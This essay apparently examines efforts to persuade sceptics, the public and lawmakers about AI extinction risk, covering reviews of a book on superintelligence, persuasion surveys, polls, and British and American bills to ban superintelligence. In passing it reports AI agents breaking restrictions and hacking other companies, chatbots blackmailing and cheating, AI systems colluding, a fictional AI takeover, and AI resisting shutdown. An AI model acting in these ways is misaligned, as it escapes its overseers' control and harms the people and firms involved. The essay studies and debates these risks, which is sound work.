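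The closing request to "regulate AI" is also vague. It may be a poor slogan for conservatives, who in the Engagious groups accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. It also leaves viewers to decide what kind of regulation they want. A mother who sees the advertisement about children may be satisfied once chatbots have an age limit, and FLI would then have to start arguing about superintelligence from the beginning.

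## Persuading sceptics and persuading newcomers

Campaigners who argue about superintelligence have to judge what their listeners already think. Newcomers need a short explanation in which each step leads to the next: companies can't choose exactly what goals their AI systems will have, a system far more capable than people would achieve its goals, and people might not survive the result. They can follow this in a minute and repeat it to a friend.

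An informed sceptic already knows the story and disagrees with one of its steps. An engineer may think, for example, that weak AI systems will show any dangerous tendencies long before a strong one can act on them. Hearing the story again will not change her mind. She wants an answer to her objection, and a proper answer might take twenty pages. Most newcomers would give up on those pages because they never had the objection.

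The same phrase can help a newcomer but fail to persuade a sceptic. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", meaning that companies train them instead of writing them line by line. This explains to a newcomer why companies can't simply write good behaviour into their systems. Collier is unconvinced because she knows that Yudkowsky predicted alien values in 2006, when he expected programmers to craft AI by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If he still predicts alien values for that reason, she says, it doesn't matter how companies make today's systems.

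### Who counts as a sceptic?

In a LessWrong debate before the book came out, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that he would be surprised if it persuaded "almost any skeptic who had expressed opinions on the topic before". He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were bad at writing for thoughtful sceptics and did not seem interested in doing so. He also considered many sceptics dishonest or unreasonable, and so hard for anyone to persuade.

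Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, partly disagreed. He expected the book to do little to persuade sceptics with fairly detailed views, who would feel that it did not even respond to them. But he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had worked hard, with the help of test readers, to reach people who doubt the claim by default and have not thought much about it. He took this to be the book's purpose.

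One commenter replied that the difference matters because most people, including most powerful people, are more like the political scientist Francis Fukuyama than like an AI researcher who has studied the arguments. Fukuyama had dismissed extinction risk when an interviewer pressed him for a view, but later thought harder and began to worry about a more gradual loss of human control. He was a sceptic by Shlegeris's definition because he had expressed an opinion, but he had no detailed view to defend.

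Another commenter listed people who do have considered views and could be useful allies, including Amodei, Bill Gates, the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. The commenter argued that campaigners often have to convince some of these people, or at least have solid answers to their best objections, to change what they do. A member of the book's team accepted the point and counted General Shanahan among this group. Others in the group had found the book compelling but not wholly convincing, and did not want to say so publicly. The team was preparing online material for them.

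The reviews after publication mostly fit Greenblatt's version. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation for a general audience. He was still not persuaded of its thesis, and said it left out most of the objections he sees on Twitter from people who know something about AI. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf described Adam Becker's review for *The Atlantic* as "scathing". Becker had already published a book attacking Silicon Valley's ideas about the future.

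Some sceptics accepted part of the book's argument. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Zvi quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent and does not believe that the chance of survival is zero, but agrees that releasing a true superintelligence with today's understanding would be profoundly dangerous. Zvi also quotes Richard Korzekwa, who helped to launch the book and calls himself somewhat sceptical. He recommends it to sceptics because they can accept some parts and reject others. But Yglesias doesn't say whether the book changed his mind, and reviews are a poor sample because people who quietly change their minds rarely write them.

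### The objections that sceptics want answered

Shlegeris, like the researcher who disputed how much the title's "it" covers, points out that capable but weaker AI systems may come first and do much of the safety research. He says Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that this would not be enough, but hardly try.

Aaron Scher commented that Shlegeris's hopes were like going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, and that people who heard of such a plan ought to be very worried. Under *The title is reasonable*, somebody answered the other researcher that solving alignment would, of course, make the problem go away. The reply is glib but relevant, because the real disagreement is over whether people can make moderately capable systems trustworthy enough to help with the rest.

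Shlegeris also admitted that nobody had yet published the most thoughtful plans for using AI in this way, and a book can't answer an objection that its critics have made only in conversation.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, shares the hope that AI can help with safety research. In this review for Lawfare, he also questions whether a misaligned AI would win. In a story in the book, an AI called Sable takes over the world, and Kraus points out that better precautions could stop it at many stages. Its makers could investigate when it starts thinking in a language they can't read, guard its files more carefully, or have cheaper AI systems watch it. He also finds it implausible that an AI clever enough to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics would appear in a world with no meaningful AI regulation.

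Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer argues that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that including steering in the definition makes every intelligent machine a threat from the start. The reviewer also says that language models only predict, and that companies turn them into agents by adding conventional software that people can understand. This account is harder to believe since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

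The most hostile of these reviews is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They accept that nobody can produce evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist. But they think a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also predict something about existing systems, and they can't find such a prediction in the book.

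Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet people like ice cream and use contraception, and the book argues that training will miss its target in a similar way. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which hold little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who will very probably condemn lending money at interest if the whole community does.

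Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the book's method. One argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so arguments about it have to rely on logic, and asking for data doesn't refute them. Another thought the dispute over alien goals didn't matter, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish goals would be dangerous too. These are fair replies, but a newcomer can't easily tell a sound argument about an untestable danger from a crank's.

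### Does the online supplement answer them?

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the book short and put further answers on its website. Joe Rogero pointed this out to Shlegeris, who had complained about missing replies. The table lists some of the online answers, as the reviewers describe them.

| Objection | Answer in the supplement | The reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|
| AI could help to solve alignment | People can't tell which proposed solutions are right | Kraus: a bold claim; AI may become useful before it becomes murderous |
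| Other AI systems could restrain a dangerous one | People couldn't steer those either, and they might collude | Kraus: they may not need perfect alignment to avoid this |
| Alarming events will lead to regulation | Humanity is bad at responding to shocks | Kraus: this would need a book of its own |
| Predicting the world is different from steering it | Good predictions sometimes require experiments | Reason: a system that can't act will simply predict less well |
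| There is no evidence of alien goals | Six cases, including blackmail, cheating and antisemitism by chatbots | Barnett and colleagues: these are human vices |
| Slow progress would allow time for corrections | Captive dragons would roast their owners however slowly they grew up | Barnett and colleagues: dragons don't exist, and repeated fixes have made real AI easier to control |

The supplement responds to many of the objections, but it did not satisfy these reviewers. Reason called it "more coherent than the book", which at least suggests that sceptics will read separate material.

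The last objection in the table matters most, because the engineer's hope of catching problems early depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see a long middle range between the two, and compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. Kraus likewise sees no reason to expect a sharp divide between the two. Collier thinks the argument requires a sudden leap in ability, though Yudkowsky told her that it doesn't.

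Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face. It happened in the middle range and OpenAI found out, so engineers had a chance to correct the problem. But a leading company had still failed to contain its agents at that stage. The book and its reviews could not discuss the attack because they were written in 2025, before it happened.

### What newcomers do with the story

Critics disagree about how well the book explains the danger to newcomers. Shlegeris praised its account of why training might produce the wrong goals, but *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that readers will remember only that AI systems are black boxes with trillions of parameters and are "grown not crafted", and will have little to say if asked how this could make an AI dangerous. Neither reviewer tested the book's explanation on newcomers, but other researchers have measured how articles, videos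 and a talk change people's estimates of the risk.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, ran ten small surveys in December 2022. It showed each of 500 American and Dutch participants one news article or video about AI and extinction. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after seeing the item. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list or added it for the first time. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

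In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which includes a passage about airstrikes on data centres, raised the average estimate by 11 points, more than any other item. Readers' worry also rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. On average these readers took the danger more seriously, even though research on fear appeals gives reason to expect that such an article would make many people defensive. The results don't show whether readers felt able to do anything about the danger.

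A milder piece in the same magazine raised the estimate by only about 4 points. The two articles differed in much more than tone, and only 50 people read each. The Observatory also found that items did better when participants trusted the outlet. Over 80% expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, and 48% to 52% of the people who saw those outlets' leading items moved AI up their list or added it. The groups were so small that the gap between 48% and 52% is two people. For Fox News, which was less trusted, the figure was about 30%.

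Most of these participants were newcomers. Only about 7% named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any material in the first round, and about 12% did in the second, after the release of ChatGPT. But there was no control group, and participants who answered the same question before and after reading about AI and extinction could guess what the researchers hoped to find. A commenter also pointed out that the participants were unusually educated and liberal. Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments did have a control group, and extinction headlines raised concern there too, so participants were probably not just trying to please the researchers.

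### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares provide the best evidence on how newcomers and better-informed people respond to the same case. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may grasp human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

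Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Each chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. The table shows results for the 89 people who answered both surveys. The total includes one person who had never heard the arguments.

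| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | -4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates changed most among people with the least exposure, as one would expect if the story was new to them. Their confidence in their estimates also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 overall. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could also worry a careful campaigner, because an hour is a short time in which to become surer about a question that divides specialists. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued,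 about the book, that nobody should become extremely confident after reading a single introduction to a controversial subject.

The average among the ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, but only two of them moved, so those two must have dropped about 40 points between them, or roughly one answer range each. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the point about language models more persuasive, but acknowledge that the evidence for any downward trend is weak.

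These experts were not necessarily sceptics either. Before the event, people's estimates did not vary significantly with how much they had read, so the survey compares listeners who were familiar with the arguments and listeners who were not, when both groups began about equally worried. It can't show how someone who knows the arguments and rejects them would respond.

The whole audience was unusual in how high it put the risk before the talk. Its median estimate was in the 40% to 60% range, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though their question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. The study also had no control group and no follow-up survey weeks later. Soares was both speaker and co-author, and people who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people answered only the first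 survey, and some of them may have been unimpressed by the talk.

### What specialists have read

Sceptical specialists may know less about the case for extinction risk than their expertise suggests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or postgraduate experience of machine learning. Two thirds were academics and about 9% worked on AI safety. The table shows how many had never heard of, or had only heard of, each of four ideas from the safety literature.

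| Idea | Meaning | Had never or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with different goals tend to want the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

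The most important gap in people's knowledge is instrumental convergence, which explains why an AI with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. People who knew about it were less likely than those who didn't to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own (29% compared with 41%). Among people who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't know about it.

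Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, even a specialist may first need the story told to newcomers. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety, and the safety researchers in the sample both know the terms and worry more than their colleagues, which could explain part of the link between familiarity and worry. People can understand an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". The 29% who knew the term but still expected AI to remain a tool need a response to their doubts rather than an introduction to the idea.

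Field also gave respondents one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about powerful technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention superhuman AI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got that far and the reading took less than five minutes, so we can't infer much from this about the effect of a long, careful reply. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One complained that the reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Barnett and colleagues later made a similar complaint about the book.

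Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and according to Field found that they preferred technical material with less philosophy, written by machine-learning researchers for their own field. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote almost the opposite kind of book, for the general public. Barnett and colleagues looked for experiments in its chapter on why AI would develop the wrong goals, and found some 800 words of conversation between two aliens.

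## What followed in polls and parliaments

Kestin and Soares could question the same people before and after a talk at Harvard. A pollster who wanted to know whether a whole country has changed its mind since 2023 would have to ask similar samples an identically worded question every year. The CAIS sentence comes closest to such a question, but the groups who answered it were too different to compare, and the main national polls of 2026 used new wording.

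### What people say when asked

The firm Public First surveyed Americans for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. About two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that 17% thought this outcome almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none.

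On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This is ten points above Politico's figure, but worry did not necessarily rise in the fortnight between the two polls. People can be concerned about a danger they consider small, as many are about plane crashes.

In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, Chapman University added questions about AI to its annual survey of what Americans fear. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that harm from AI to politics ranked third and harm to the economy seventh, with corrupt officials first. The questions were new, so the results don't show a trend either.

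| Date | Pollster or sponsor | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Agreed with the CAIS sentence (adults) | 59% |
| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Agreed with the CAIS sentence (voters) | 70% |
| October 2025 | Published by the Future of Life Institute | Agreed with its Statement on Superintelligence | 64% |
| April 2026 | NORC for Chapman University | Afraid or very afraid that AI will harm politics | 52% |
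| September 2026 | Public First for Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

The percentages vary because the questions differ. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both want stricter rules for AI, which is a reason to check their figures against others. Politico and Quinnipiac, which are not campaigning for such rules, found majorities of a similar size.

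Most Americans agreed with the CAIS statement in 2023, before ControlAI had briefed any lawmakers and before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Later campaigns therefore did not create that majority, though they may have made people more certain or more willing to act.

Support for stopping AI is weaker than concern about it. In Politico's poll, according to Sputnik, 48% favoured a pause in developing more advanced systems and 31% wanted development to continue. To make AI safer, 43% would accept America falling behind other countries, while 37% would rather take the risk and stay ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises the network's own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

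### Who brings it up unprompted?

None of these percentages shows how many people would have mentioned AI without being asked about it. The issues people bring up themselves give a politician a better idea of how they will vote.

In 2022 and 2023, few people named AI when the Existential Risk Observatory asked an open question about causes of extinction. The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 ranking comes closer to measuring political priorities, and it put AI below several more familiar problems.

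The US midterm elections of November 2026 showed that people will vote on at least one AI issue. Giella reports that 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres passed, while Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives about 33 of roughly 45. Senator Bernie Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message". But Landes points out that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Their votes don't necessarily show opposition to superintelligence.

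### ControlAI's campaign among lawmakers

ControlAI briefs lawmakers one-to-one on extinction risk without waiting for voters to raise it, then publishes the names of those who agree to support its campaign. MPs briefed later can see that the signatories include members of several parties and the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, which makes it less risky to sign.

California Insider reported that ControlAI had more than 100 supporters in the UK Parliament by December 2025. By August 2026, *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign's home page, gave totals of over 125 in Britain and over 30 in Canada. ControlAI also said there that its staff had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. These are the campaign's own totals, but anyone can check the published names. Most of Parliament has not signed, since the House of Commons alone has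 650 members and the British total also includes members of the House of Lords.

The briefings may not be the main reason some of these lawmakers signed. ControlAI itself partly credits the thousands of messages lawmakers received from the public. It had asked lawmakers to support binding regulation, not specifically a ban. Labour had already promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, months before the briefings began, so a Labour MP who signed might only have wanted the government to keep that promise.

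Some parliamentarians were also interested in the subject long before ControlAI existed. In a January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. These demands closely match ControlAI's, but the peer had first spoken about AI in the Lords as a hereditary member in their twenties.

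### Alex Sobel's bill

By December 2025, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was calling for rules on superintelligence. His case, set out in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), relied on the manifesto promise. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, was online by 22 May 2026, and ControlAI said that supporters would soon introduce it. Sobel had also proposed an amendment with ControlAI that could have given superintelligence its first definition in law, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

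Sobel explained his reasons in an article that PoliticsHome had published by late July. He cited warnings of extinction from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. He also wrote that nobody would control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". That wording is close to a condition in the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He may have taken it from the book, from ControlAI or from somebody else who had read the book.

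Sobel presented the danger as a threat to British sovereignty when he introduced the bill on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him as saying that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control". The second phrase was a slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. MPs who find talk of extinction far-fetched may still respond to a warning about national security.

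Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Their letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's longer list, because its signatories endorsed a particular bill.

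### The bill from Sanders and Casar

Sanders raised concerns about AI's effect on jobs before he took up extinction risk. His office warned in October 2025 that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). In the summer of 2026 he proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

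*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, explains what prompted the bill. Sanders says that "nearly every day" there is a frightening new story about companies losing control of their technology. The announcement describes how OpenAI's agents broke their restrictions in July, and says companies have failed to act on earlier promises to stop if AI became unsafe. Casar adds that AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Neither man mentions a campaign group, book or open letter.

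Campaigners may still have had some influence. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says that ControlAI, which he founded, had shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. But he does not claim that Sanders used the draft, which would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Sanders and Casar would also pause work on advanced AI.

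The table compares the British and American bills.

| | Sobel's bill | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by getting round or overpowering human authorities | AI that surpasses people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Other AI | Monitoring and limits on anything that could help to build superintelligence | A pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new federal department has safety rules in place |
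| Maximum penalties | Large fines or prison | 20 years in prison |
| Other countries | The government must seek a global ban | The government must pursue international agreements |
| Latest step | Second reading due on 13 November 2026 | In committee in both chambers on 2 December 2026 |

The American definition may cause trouble because Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". An opponent could argue that some existing models already do this. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill itself uses the narrower definition given in the table.

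Neither bill is close to becoming law. Pinsent Masons notes that British bills from individual MPs very rarely pass, because they get little parliamentary time and lack government support. The American bill has not advanced since September, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. He is due to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, which would let him hold hearings, though the bill went to the Commerce Committee. If Congress passed the bill, President Trump could veto it.

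### Governments that said no

Before the summer, the British government took superintelligence seriously but made no commitment to limit it. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" about the technology and said that its possible development "must be taken seriously". In July 2026, another minister told the Lords that a planned regulation bill would help drive growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government then rejected Sobel's bill, though Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

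Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that Trump, in a speech to the United Nations the day before Sanders introduced his bill, said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". His administration has also ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before they release a new model. It has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as a process for companies to share models with the government first.

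Despite their warnings, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called in September for "pacing" AI development rather than for a ban. Miotti objected that reaching superintelligence more slowly would not remove the danger. Some employees of AI companies went further. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) names an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who supported the American bill.

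### What came before the summer and what came after

The timeline separates the campaign's progress from other events that could have changed lawmakers' minds.

| Date | ControlAI and lawmakers | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | ControlAI starts its briefings | |
| December 2025 | Over 100 UK supporters; Sobel calls for rules on superintelligence | |
| By 22 May 2026 | Draft UK bill online | |
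| 21 July 2026 | | OpenAI reveals that its agents hacked other companies |
| Late July 2026 | Sobel has announced a bill for September | Over 1,000 AI company employees ask for ways to slow AI |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill | |
| 8 September 2026 | Sobel introduces his bill | Jacob Coxon's warning, by Miotti's dating |
| 11 September 2026 | Over 70 UK lawmakers back the ban | |
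| Mid-September 2026 | | Company heads call for "pacing" |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill | |
| 3 November 2026 | | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

ControlAI's strongest claim to credit is in Britain, because it wrote the bill and was planning for its introduction two months before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the attack. The attack and Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the bill, though they may explain why it got so much attention.

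Miotti probably credits Coxon with some of his own staff's work on the September letter. He says Coxon's warning made lawmakers "wake up" and that more than 70 of them called for a ban three days later. But agreeing a text and collecting 70 signatures from several parties usually takes longer than that. ControlAI already had a list of sympathetic lawmakers to ask, so at least some of the names may have come from its earlier work.

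In the United States, there is stronger evidence that the attack on Hugging Face influenced politicians. Sanders and Casar cited it when they announced their bill, several days before Coxon resigned. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties also cited escaped AI agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. But politicians may prefer to mention a shocking event than a lobbyist, so their stated reasons are not a complete record of what influenced them.

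Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders planned to cite Hinton, Bengio, several company heads and the employees' letter on pacing AI in his Senate speech on 2 December. So open letters gave him names to quote, as their organisers had hoped, but he also pointed to recent failures in banking, air travel and email. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) adds that Amodei had just announced that Anthropic was halting work on its most advanced models.

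The polls have the same problem. Politico's survey took place within a week of Coxon's warning, and nobody had asked a similar sample the same question in June. If Public First repeats the survey in a quieter month, we will learn whether the concern lasted, but not how high it was before the summer.

ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings more directly by randomly choosing 50 of 100 lawmakers to brief first, then counting how many in each half mention superintelligence in Parliament over the next two months. Both halves would see the same news, so a large difference between them would probably be due to the briefings.
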